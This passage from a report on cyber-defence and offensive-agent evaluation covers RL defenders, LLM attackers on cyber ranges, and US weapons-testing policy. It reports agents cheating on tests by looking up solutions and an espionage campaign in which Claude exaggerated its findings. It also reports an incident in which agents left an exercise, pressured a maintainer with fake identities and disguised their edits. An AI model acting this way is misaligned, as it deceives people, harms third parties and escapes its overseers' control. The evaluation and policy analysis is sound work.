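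Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, treat each machine as a separate "entity". Their policy uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It turns the description of each machine i into a list of numbers kᵢ and compares it with another list, q, which represents the defender. The probability of acting on machine i is

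P(i) = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of each list. The sum covers whatever machines are present, so the formula works for ten machines or for forty.

The tests of the policy used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator that Dstl supported. At each step, the defender can restore one machine or make one harder to attack. The scripted attacker picks its targets at random, and every third step it can use an attack that always succeeds. Three agents trained on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines, with a new layout for each episode. Each agent then defended 1,000 random networks of each size without further training. The score is the average percentage of machines that stay uncompromised. The number in brackets is the same result expressed as the average number of compromised machines.

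| Agent trained on | Tested on 10 machines | Tested on 20 machines | Tested on 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.3 (0.74) | 97.6 (0.96) |
| 20 machines | 93.8 (0.62) | 96.2 (0.75) | 95.5 (1.80) |
| 40 machines | 92.8 (0.72) | 96.3 (0.75) | 97.6 (0.96) |

An agent trained only on networks of ten machines defended networks of 40 as well as an agent trained on networks of 40. On networks of 40, the agent trained on 20 had a percentage score only two points below the others, but it left almost twice as many machines compromised. The agent trained on 40 scored just 16 on at least one network of ten. The paper's table and text disagree about how much this agent's scores varied, so it is hard to know how often it did that badly.

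The agent transfers well, but the task may be too easy for this to prove much. The defender always sees which machines are compromised, the attacker can take at most one per step, and the defender can restore one per step. A simple rule of restoring any compromised machine might do nearly as well on a network of any size. Symes Thompson and colleagues compared their agent with standard learned policies but not with a rule like this.

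King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set a harder test in the same simulator. Their agents trained on one network, not on a new one each episode, and then defended 50 new networks of the same size. They use a graph neural network, which also takes into account how the machines are connected. In simplified form, each layer updates its description of a machine as follows:

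new description = σ(W × average over the machine and its neighbours + b)

W depends on the number of facts that describe a machine, not the number of machines. In the table, a score of 1 means the attacker never compromised anything.

| Defender | 10 machines | 20 machines | 40 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fixed-size policy | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph network with a fixed-size output | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
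| Graph network, each machine judged separately | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Graph network with a summary of the whole network | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.996 |

The second row shows that giving an agent a map of the network is not enough if its list of actions has a fixed length. The scores in the last row do not rise steadily with size, perhaps because each agent had only one training network and some networks were more useful for training than others. King and colleagues suggest that the larger training network gave the agent more varied experience. The best 40-machine agent stayed close to perfect on networks of up to 50 machines, then got worse as the networks grew towards 100.

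King and colleagues also tested their agents on CAGE 2. On the standard network, the best competition entry scored −54.6 in total across six tests, while the graph agent with the summary scored −60.1, so being more general lowered its score by about 10%. When they shuffled all the machines, that agent's score changed by less than 2%, but the version with a fixed-size output fell to −1,951, about as bad as choosing actions at random. Adding or removing one machine made little difference to the two flexible agents, but adding eight users' machines at once made both perform much worse.

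### One agent for five networks

Dudman and Bull's method, TERLA, instead keeps the action list the same length however many machines join the network. Its agent chooses among five general instructions, such as "re-image the most compromised host" or "do nothing". A fixed rule then uses the intrusion alarms to determine which host is most compromised.

They trained and tested it on the five parts of the CAGE 4 network. Four parts have room for 16 machines each, and the fifth has room for 48. The number of active machines varied between episodes. They used the attackers supplied with the challenge.

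| Defence | Average score | Improvement over no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | – |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Five standard agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Five TERLA agents | −2,773 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied five times | −2,048 | 69% |

The single agent did best, probably because it learned from all five parts at once. It also acted only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agents, which matters because restoring a machine interrupts someone's work. The result shows that one policy can handle networks of several sizes. However, the agent had trained on the same five parts it later defended, so the earlier tests are better evidence of how an agent would perform on a network it has never seen.

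Some of TERLA's flexibility also comes from the hand-written rule that finds the target. Entries that relied on hand-written rules also did well in the CAGE 4 competition. The highest-scoring entry that did not rely on them, by King and colleagues, finished fifth overall. The competition's organisers blamed the random layout of each episode for the poor results of many other learning agents.

### Networks that change in the middle of an attack

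All these tests change the network between episodes, but on a real network an attacker may cut off a section, or an administrator may connect new machines, while the agent is defending it. Ramamurthy and Dhir, funded by DARPA's CASTLE programme, tested a mid-episode change by switching the CAGE 2 network to a different layout halfway through a 100-step episode.

Their agent also uses a graph neural network. It had trained on eight layouts, including the new one. The attackers were scripted. The table shows the average score per step, where −3 is the worst.

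| Defender | Step 50, before the change | Step 75 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurthy and Dhir's agent | −0.71 | −1.31 | −1.20 |
| An earlier graph-based agent | −0.92 | −0.88 | −1.07 |
| Standard agent, trained on the old layout | −0.47 | −2.78 | −2.84 |
| Standard agent, trained on the new layout | – | −1.03 | −0.59 |

The standard agent performed best of the three before the change but was almost useless after it. Ramamurthy and Dhir describe their agent's performance loss as minimal, but its penalty per step rose by more than 80% between steps 50 and 75. The earlier graph-based agent's performance hardly changed, and it scored better than theirs after the change. By step 100, an agent specialized in the new layout did better than both.

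A defender who can foresee the possible layouts might therefore do well to train a specialist for each and switch between them, but it is hard to notice a change of layout at the right moment. An agent that can handle any layout does not need to notice the change, but it needs more training. Ramamurthy and Dhir report that theirs needed three to ten times as much as other leading agents. On the ordinary CAGE 2 network, another version of their agent scored −42 against B-line, worse than the Cardiff agent's −13.

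Nor did it learn to cope with unlimited variety. With 128 layouts in training, that version scored −48, but with 1,024 it scored −178.

### Attackers who depart from the script

A new network layout is not aimed at the defending agent. To test how defenders cope with new attacker behaviour, King and colleagues made "sleepy" versions of the two CAGE 2 attackers. These follow the usual strategies but have a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. They should be easier to stop because they act only about half the time.

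King and colleagues' agent scored 50% better against the sleepy B-line than against the ordinary one. The Cardiff agent, which had performed best on the standard task, did far worse, and its penalty grew by 1,982% in the worst case. It contains two expert policies, one for each original attacker, and a rule for identifying which attacker it is facing. When Meander slowed down, this rule selected the B-line policy.

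An intruder could therefore have beaten one of the best defenders in the competition by pausing from time to time. King and colleagues found this weakness by imitating a human, who works more slowly than a program. They were not searching for weaknesses, so their result gives only a lower bound on the agent's opponent loss.

The agent with the fixed-size output coped very well with the sleepy attackers, but its score fell to −1,951 when the machines changed places. Coping with a new attacker is therefore a separate ability from coping with a new network.

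An agent trained against one attacker can sometimes defend against another. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained one version of their agent only against Meander, and it scored −16 against B-line. A version trained only against B-line scored −21 against Meander. These are respectable scores, but the two attackers are similar, since they operate in the same simulated network and target the same server.

Scripted attackers also become less useful as networks grow. When Ramamurthy and Dhir enlarged the CAGE 2 network from 13 machines to 1,000, the penalty against Meander, an attacker that explores one section at a time, was much lower, at only 2.4 points. Meander probably gets lost in a network that size. Ramamurthy and Dhir acknowledge that designing a good attacker for large networks is difficult.

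None of the groups that built these agents trained an attacker to beat a finished defender, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Their scores on unfamiliar networks therefore measure expected loss, not loss against an opponent trained to beat the defender. It would not be hard to try training such an opponent, since King and colleagues have published the code for their agents and experiments. Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, and suggest using language-model agents, which can already attack networks, as more varied opponents. FARLAND, an early simulator, included attackers that tamper with what the defender observes.

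### Disputed scores and rewards

Some criticism from within the field concerns the way researchers keep score. In most simulators the attacker moves, the defender moves, and only then does the software count the damage. If an attacker takes over a third machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the official count is two. Bates and colleagues propose recording the higher of the two counts:

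score at step t = max(compromised during the step, compromised at its end)

The brief compromise matters because an attacker may need only a moment on a machine to copy a password.

They used this measure to compare types of reward. The usual type combines many penalties, such as those for each infected machine and for certain actions the agent takes. A "sparse" reward is much simpler, such as +1 when no machine is compromised and −1 when all are. Against a scripted attacker in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents with this sparse reward had an average of 2.0 machines compromised per step, compared with 6.2 for agents with the usual type.

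The advantage was smaller in a corrected version of CAGE 2, where agents trained with the best sparse reward had 1.29 compromised machines per step, compared with 1.41 for agents trained with the standard reward. The sparse-reward agents confined most intrusions to users' machines, which Bates and colleagues consider closer to the purpose of network security. But the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode against these agents, compared with 0.03 times against the standard-reward agents. If a military mission depended on that server, a commander might well prefer a standard-reward agent, even though more machines would be compromised.

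The order of moves mattered even more. When the attacker always moved first, agents with the best sparse reward had an average of 0.9 machines compromised per step. When the order varied, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 4.5. For agents with the usual reward, it rose from 5.7 to 13.2. All the agents were tested under the same conditions in which they had trained, so a failure of transfer does not explain the increase. The fixed order had made the task easier than it would be against real intruders, who do not alternate moves with the defender.

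Luck in training also made a large difference. Bates and colleagues repeated the training 25 times with the best sparse reward on networks of 50 machines with varying order. The agents averaged 18 compromised machines per step, but the best had fewer than one. A paper that reports a single successful training run may therefore be very misleading about how reliable its method is.

### From simulated to working networks

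Hicks and colleagues divide the simulation-to-reality gap for cyber defence into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. The second comes from representing a network as the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a learning agent needs. Better virtual machines can reduce the first part but not the second.

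Some simulators, for example, give the agent a list of the infected machines. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation because no real monitoring tool could supply it reliably. The Yawning Titan results above depend on this kind of information. CAGE 4 replaces it with fallible alarms, and the newer simulator Cyberwheel builds its observations from existing detection tools.

Most simulators also treat all actions as equally fast, but restoring a real machine can take minutes, during which the attacker keeps working. CAGE 4 allows for this by making a restore last five steps. Simulated attacks end after a fixed number of steps, and the network then resets, whereas real intruders may enter a network months or years before they do any damage.

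Learning agents are poorly prepared for patient intruders because they usually give later rewards less weight. Dudman and Bull's agents multiply a reward by 0.97 for every step of delay, so damage 200 steps ahead counts for only 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, of the same damage now. The agent therefore has almost no incentive to look early for an intruder who stays quiet for long enough.

The UK's ARCD programme has gone furthest to close the gap between simulated and real networks. It developed four simulators, ranging from the abstract Yawning Titan to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE, a simulator of intermediate realism, and then move it to a real system in PalisAIDE. According to Hicks and colleagues, the programme reported some success but found the move a significant engineering challenge. Its researchers also claim that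 an agent successfully defended a physical test network of servers, laptops, sensors and a small robot against a real attack. This is the strongest claim so far that such an agent can work outside a simulator, but the test network had no users who depended on it and no enemy who had spent months studying it.

Hicks and colleagues think it is more important to describe the defence problem correctly than to improve the learning algorithms. The description should include which services must stay available and what the attacker wants. King and colleagues add that someone still has to turn their agents' simple actions into real security rules and find out how the agents would affect the network's users.

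Dudman and Bull recommend that TERLA next advise human operators of an emulated network with a real intrusion detector. The operators could then reject bad recommendations, such as shutting down a machine that somebody needs.

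## Attacking agents in cyber ranges and on real networks

Researchers test attacking agents on more realistic networks than most defensive agents train on. These networks, called cyber ranges, consist of working computers and are isolated so that an attack can't harm anyone outside. The attackers are usually LLMs with hacking tools. They aren't trained on the range beforehand, so the tests measure zero-shot transfer to an unfamiliar network. However, the best-known results come from ranges that nobody was defending.

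### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a range called "The Last Ones" that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, the agent has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

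Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that LLMs read and write. The last two rows of the table come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the other rows come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
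| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

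Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software that companies often use. The agents started with access to the network and were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. In the spring of 2026, AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. No title or summary in its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 announces such a range.

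Simpler tests without defenders are already too easy for recent models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAND study in which people had eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 to solve hacking challenges. They almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers conclude that tests now need active defenders, even though such tests cost more and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

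### What an undefended network tests

Even in an undefended range, an agent has to discover which machines exist, what they run and how to get from one to the next, and it has to change its plan when an attack fails. An agent that does all this has applied general knowledge about networks to one it hasn't seen.

But the network stays the same unless the agent changes it, and a wrong guess wastes only time, as in ScrambleToolBench. On a defended network, a wrong guess can also lock an account, and a route that worked an hour ago may no longer exist.

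Even a small risk of discovery adds up over a long attack. If each action has an independent chance d of alerting a defender, the chance that n actions all go unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ

For an attack of 500 actions, this is about 61% if d is 0.1%, but less than 1% if d is 1%. These values of d are invented, and a real defender might notice an alert too late or ignore it. Still, two agents with the same score on The Last Ones could have very different chances against a company that watches its network, because the score doesn't account for how easily an agent is detected.

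A range also has to be unfamiliar for the result to count as transfer. In one commercial practice network, a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags, the hidden pieces of text that prove an attacker has got in. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) invalidated the run because the agents had looked up published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 of the captured flags as legitimate. AISI also found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

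### Ranges with defences

The simplest defences to add are fixed security controls. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that has broken into a machine can keep its access. After the agent finishes, the test software cancels the agent's original login, restarts services and, in some tasks, reboots the machine. Five agents using the same harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 28% to 42% of the 203 tasks.

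On 128 of these tasks, Chen and colleagues also switched on controls such as a check that rejects programs without a valid signature. Success rates were only 5.5% to 13.3%. The two sets of tasks differ, so the controls may not explain the whole drop. The controls also never reacted to the agents, so these tasks did not test the agents against an active opponent.

Even without the controls, the agents had most trouble with steps that depended on how the machine responded. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote valid files in 59% of tasks but got the operating system to accept them in only 43%. Chen and colleagues suggest that models can write such files because they have seen many of them in training, whereas getting one accepted requires responding to a particular machine's errors and permissions. ScrambleToolBench isolates the same difficulty by removing the names of tools. The agents also often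 damaged legitimate services, which would attract attention on a real network.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) went further by including a defender that reacts. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal machines, 113 of which play no part in the intended attack. Some ranges have antivirus software, decoy machines that record any contact, or another agent that defends the network by responding to signs such as repeated failed logins.

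GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested. Starting with a single network address, it solved 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through these networks. Agents could adapt to some of the defences. For example, when antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious program, the agent could change the program and quickly regain access. But the agents also repeatedly set off decoys, left warnings in the logs and wasted many steps on machines with no weakness. The 31.7% combines ranges with and without these defences, so it doesn't show how much the defences held the agents back.

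Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made that comparison by running the same attacker on the same networks with and without defending agents. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defenders ran either the same model or the smaller alias2-mini. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and the rest work for a company that sells cyber ranges, so both firms would benefit if customers wanted defended ranges. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in one-hour sessions.

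| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all the machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success rate as 0% to 55% once defenders are present. That range excludes defences on a single machine, against which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags. On the smaller network, the attacker went around the protected web server and exploited the same weakness in a second one.

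The zeros overstate the defenders' success. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which in a real company would also cut off staff and customers. The defenders also finished their initial work within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag even unopposed. The result therefore depended mainly on which side moved first, and the attacker had little chance to show whether it could adapt.

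The attacker had more time on two professional training ranges, but the defenders had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and its administrators' passwords. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. Security measures already in place contributed to that result, at least when alias2-mini was the defender.

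On a simulated company network, a defender running Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. When alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace passwords and it locked itself out. As in the Monopoly experiments, noticing a change and coping with it were separate abilities.

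Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult, because better models improve both sides. That is plausible, but the results on the company network show that the difficulty depends on which side has the better model. Unlike the attackers of KataGo, neither side practised against its opponent beforehand, so these results don't show how an attacking agent would fare against defenders who had studied it.

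### Why one score understates an attacker

An attacker can also improve an agent between attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that most evaluations don't account for this, even though hacking is unusually well suited to self-improvement. This is because attackers usually know at once whether an attack has worked, and the proceeds of a successful attack can pay for a lot of computing.

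They examined five ways to improve an agent without outside help:

- Let it try the same task again.
- Allow it more actions in each attempt.
- Have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure.
- Train the model on its earlier successes.
- Have the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning how it plans and uses its tools.

Wei and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download, mainly on 36 challenges from a hacking competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of them on one attempt. Using eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, which costs less than $36, they raised its success rate to above 80%. Rewriting the instructions worked best within that budget, and it needs only one extra call to the model before each new attempt.

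Extra attempts help because an agent that usually fails at a task may still succeed occasionally. To estimate the benefit, Wei and colleagues ran the agent 12 times on each task. If c of these runs succeeded, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

If the agent succeeded in 3 of the 12 runs, for example, its estimated chance of success is 25% with one attempt and 84% with five. For a task that it never solved, the estimate stays at zero however many attempts it gets, so the average gain shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Allowing more actions per attempt also had limited benefit, because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

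Training the model on just 33 of its own successful runs improved its performance on challenges it had not seen. But longer training made its solutions more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

Most of the gains that take little computing are possible only against a target that the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on his own computer. Wei and colleagues call such targets "non-stateful". A live network is "stateful" because it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, such as locked accounts and blocked addresses. In their study, the attacker gets only one attempt at a stateful target. He can still prepare by studying the target and practising on an imitation of it, but this takes more computing, and the value of the practice depends on how closely the imitation matches the target.

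This study tested a now-old model on easy challenges, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which also appears in newer results. In the ranges built by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% over three attempts but solved 43.9% of the tasks at least once. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Attackers don't have to follow such a limit, and they can modify models much stronger than Qwen2.5. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

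An attacker who gets only one attempt at each network can also improve the odds of success by attacking many networks. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any one company and is sent against 30, the chance that it gets into at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, assuming the outcomes are independent. This helps a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs, but is much less useful to a military commander who needs to get into a particular network on a particular night.

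### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, while people chose the targets and made the most important decisions.

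Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its findings, reported login details that did not work and presented public information as secret, mistakes that would matter in any operation. The people running the campaign therefore had to check its claims, which reduced the advantage of letting it work alone.

The campaign is better evidence of usefulness in real operations than a score on a cyber range, because the networks were not set up as tests. But the 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult or important that work was. Choosing a target takes a person a few minutes and may matter more than a thousand automated probes. The public account also comes from Anthropic, whose model the spies used, and outsiders cannot use it to check how well each target was defended.

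### When tests reached real organisations

In 2026, agents attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models had made 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, with internet access and with their developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten attempts, agents had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

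In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The attempt failed, but the agent had adapted to people who resisted it, which none of AISI's ranges had required.

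AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the activity had begun three days earlier. It worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and it contacted the people affected. Its investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It is now tightening internet access in its ranges and adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

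The test conditions were unusual in that faulty instructions led the agent, in some runs, to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. However, agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The incident is evidence both of how capable such agents are and of whether developers can keep them under control, which are separate questions.

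Other tests that summer did end in break-ins. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it later temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

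### How much the real cases add

These cases confirm that agents can operate on real networks. They are a poor guide to how often agents succeed, because a break-in at a well-known company makes the news while most failed attacks go unreported or unnoticed. Three breached organisations could result from three attempts or three thousand. Attackers also tend to get into the easiest targets, so a list of victims contains a larger share of weak networks than a random sample would.

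We know the total number of runs in AISI's incident, which is unusual. Agents went outside the exercise in ten of 122 runs, but that rate doesn't measure how often an attack would work, since most of the agents never tried to attack a real target.

Authorised tests on working networks avoid some of these problems, because the testers know about failures as well as successes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which a group of agents called ARTEMIS looked for weaknesses in a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human participants. AISI had several models examine a copy of its own research platform with identical defences, and all of them found problems worth fixing. Finding a weakness with the owner's permission is easier than exploiting it while the owner tries to stop you, but both tests used networks built for ordinary work.

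In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Results from an undefended range could not show that a model has this ability.

OpenAI wrote the definition and decided that its own model met it. A company might apply such a label too readily, out of caution or to advertise a powerful product, or too reluctantly, because the label makes the product harder to sell. OpenAI accepted a commercial cost by restricting access to Astra's full hacking abilities. That suggests it took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how Astra would perform against a defender who adapts.

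## Military test requirements and field trials

Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required the armed forces to test autonomous weapons with an adaptive enemy in mind. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

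This text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) to update it within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

### What "sufficient confidence" means

The 2012 version was stricter, in that it called for testing to "ensure" that weapons would work against adaptive adversaries and didn't limit the countermeasures to realistic ones. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the new wording a softer requirement. It also better reflects what testing can show, because no finite series of tests can ensure success against an opponent who keeps looking for weaknesses. However, the directive's section on testing still uses "ensure" when it states the aim of having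 weapons work against adaptive adversaries.

The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits what the testers have to consider. In the notation for opponent loss, it defines B, the set of plans the enemy can carry out, but someone has to decide which plans belong in that set. For example, if the testers assume that the enemy will never obtain the weapon's software, they can leave out the kind of attack that beat KataGo.

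The directive doesn't give a number for "sufficient". Suppose a weapon succeeds in all of n independent trials under the same conditions. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14% after 20 trials without a failure and 1% after 300. Few programmes can afford 300 realistic trials of an expensive weapon. Even if they could, the calculation would bound only the expected loss under the conditions that testers sampled, not the loss when an enemy chooses the conditions.

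The directive's definition of "failure" covers both kinds of change. Failure can result from software errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, and also from jamming, spoofing and decoys. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. This rules out avoiding unintended attacks by never engaging a target, as the agent in Scenario Zero would do by aborting every mission.

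A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from its operator. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, it can only stop. This requirement protects people the commander never meant to attack, but an enemy who learns the limits can use them to make the weapon stop.

### Who does the adapting

Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on engineers to respond to change. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new data. Before the weapon enters service, testers must also show that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. So the policy doesn't assume that an agent will transfer to new conditions by itself.

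But after each correction, the department has to check that the change hasn't damaged any critical safety features, and some changes may require it to repeat operational testing of the whole system. This testing slows the frequent updates that Tseng and colleagues suggested as a defence.

An agent that learns from its own experience is harder to fit into this scheme, because its behaviour can change without an engineer changing its software. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and it requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment after the weapon enters service. But it doesn't set out how to test an agent whose behaviour on one mission depends on what happened in earlier ones. A reasonable test would have to cover whole campaigns, as the Navy researchers' software does.

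Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its environment or the expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. This is one of the directive's best provisions, because it requires a new review when the enemy changes as well as when the software does. However, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, and enemy countermeasures are most likely to be changing at such times.

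The directive doesn't cover some of the agents in this report. It exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, including software that attacks or defends networks. It also exempts unarmed vehicles, so a reconnaissance drone could use the same navigation agent as an attack drone without meeting the directive's requirement on adaptive adversaries.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for well-defined uses and for testing of safety, security and robustness within those uses. The Pentagon's ethical principle on reliability has almost the same wording. Neither mentions an opponent who adapts, so Directive 3000.09 is more demanding on this point.

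NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This comes close to requiring transfer, and is hard to reconcile with testing only within defined uses. Testers can't just list the unintended conditions, because any condition on the list becomes an intended one. One way around this is to have a separate team choose the novelties in secret, as in SAIL-ON.

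### The people who have to run the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy weapons, has to set standards for realistic tests and judge whether the major programmes meet them. The directive includes "potential adversary action" in those judgements. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, saying some of its work was redundant. Testing against an adaptive enemy takes more labour than running a fixed checklist, because someone has to play the enemy well.

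Other organisations may take over some of this work. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a plan for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office would handle technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests.

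Having the same group test and deploy drones has some advantages. The people who will use the drones know how an enemy is likely to respond, and they will suffer if the drones fail. But unlike an independent tester, a task force under pressure to deploy quickly has a reason to test its own equipment leniently.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine, which says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If that changes, testing will become more important because more agents will have to handle unexpected situations before anyone can correct them.

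AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said that people would need to trust it to use violence only where they intended.

For an audit published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use. A careful team should find some risks, so this isn't necessarily bad news. More worryingly, officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.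 Without monitoring, an army may not learn that conditions have changed until a system fails.

However, the GAO was checking the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey doesn't show how many finished weapons meet the adaptive-adversary requirement, but it suggests the Pentagon is short of people to help projects follow its guidelines. By February 2026 the division that teaches those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the department didn't expect to fill the rest.

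### SABER's attacks on working systems

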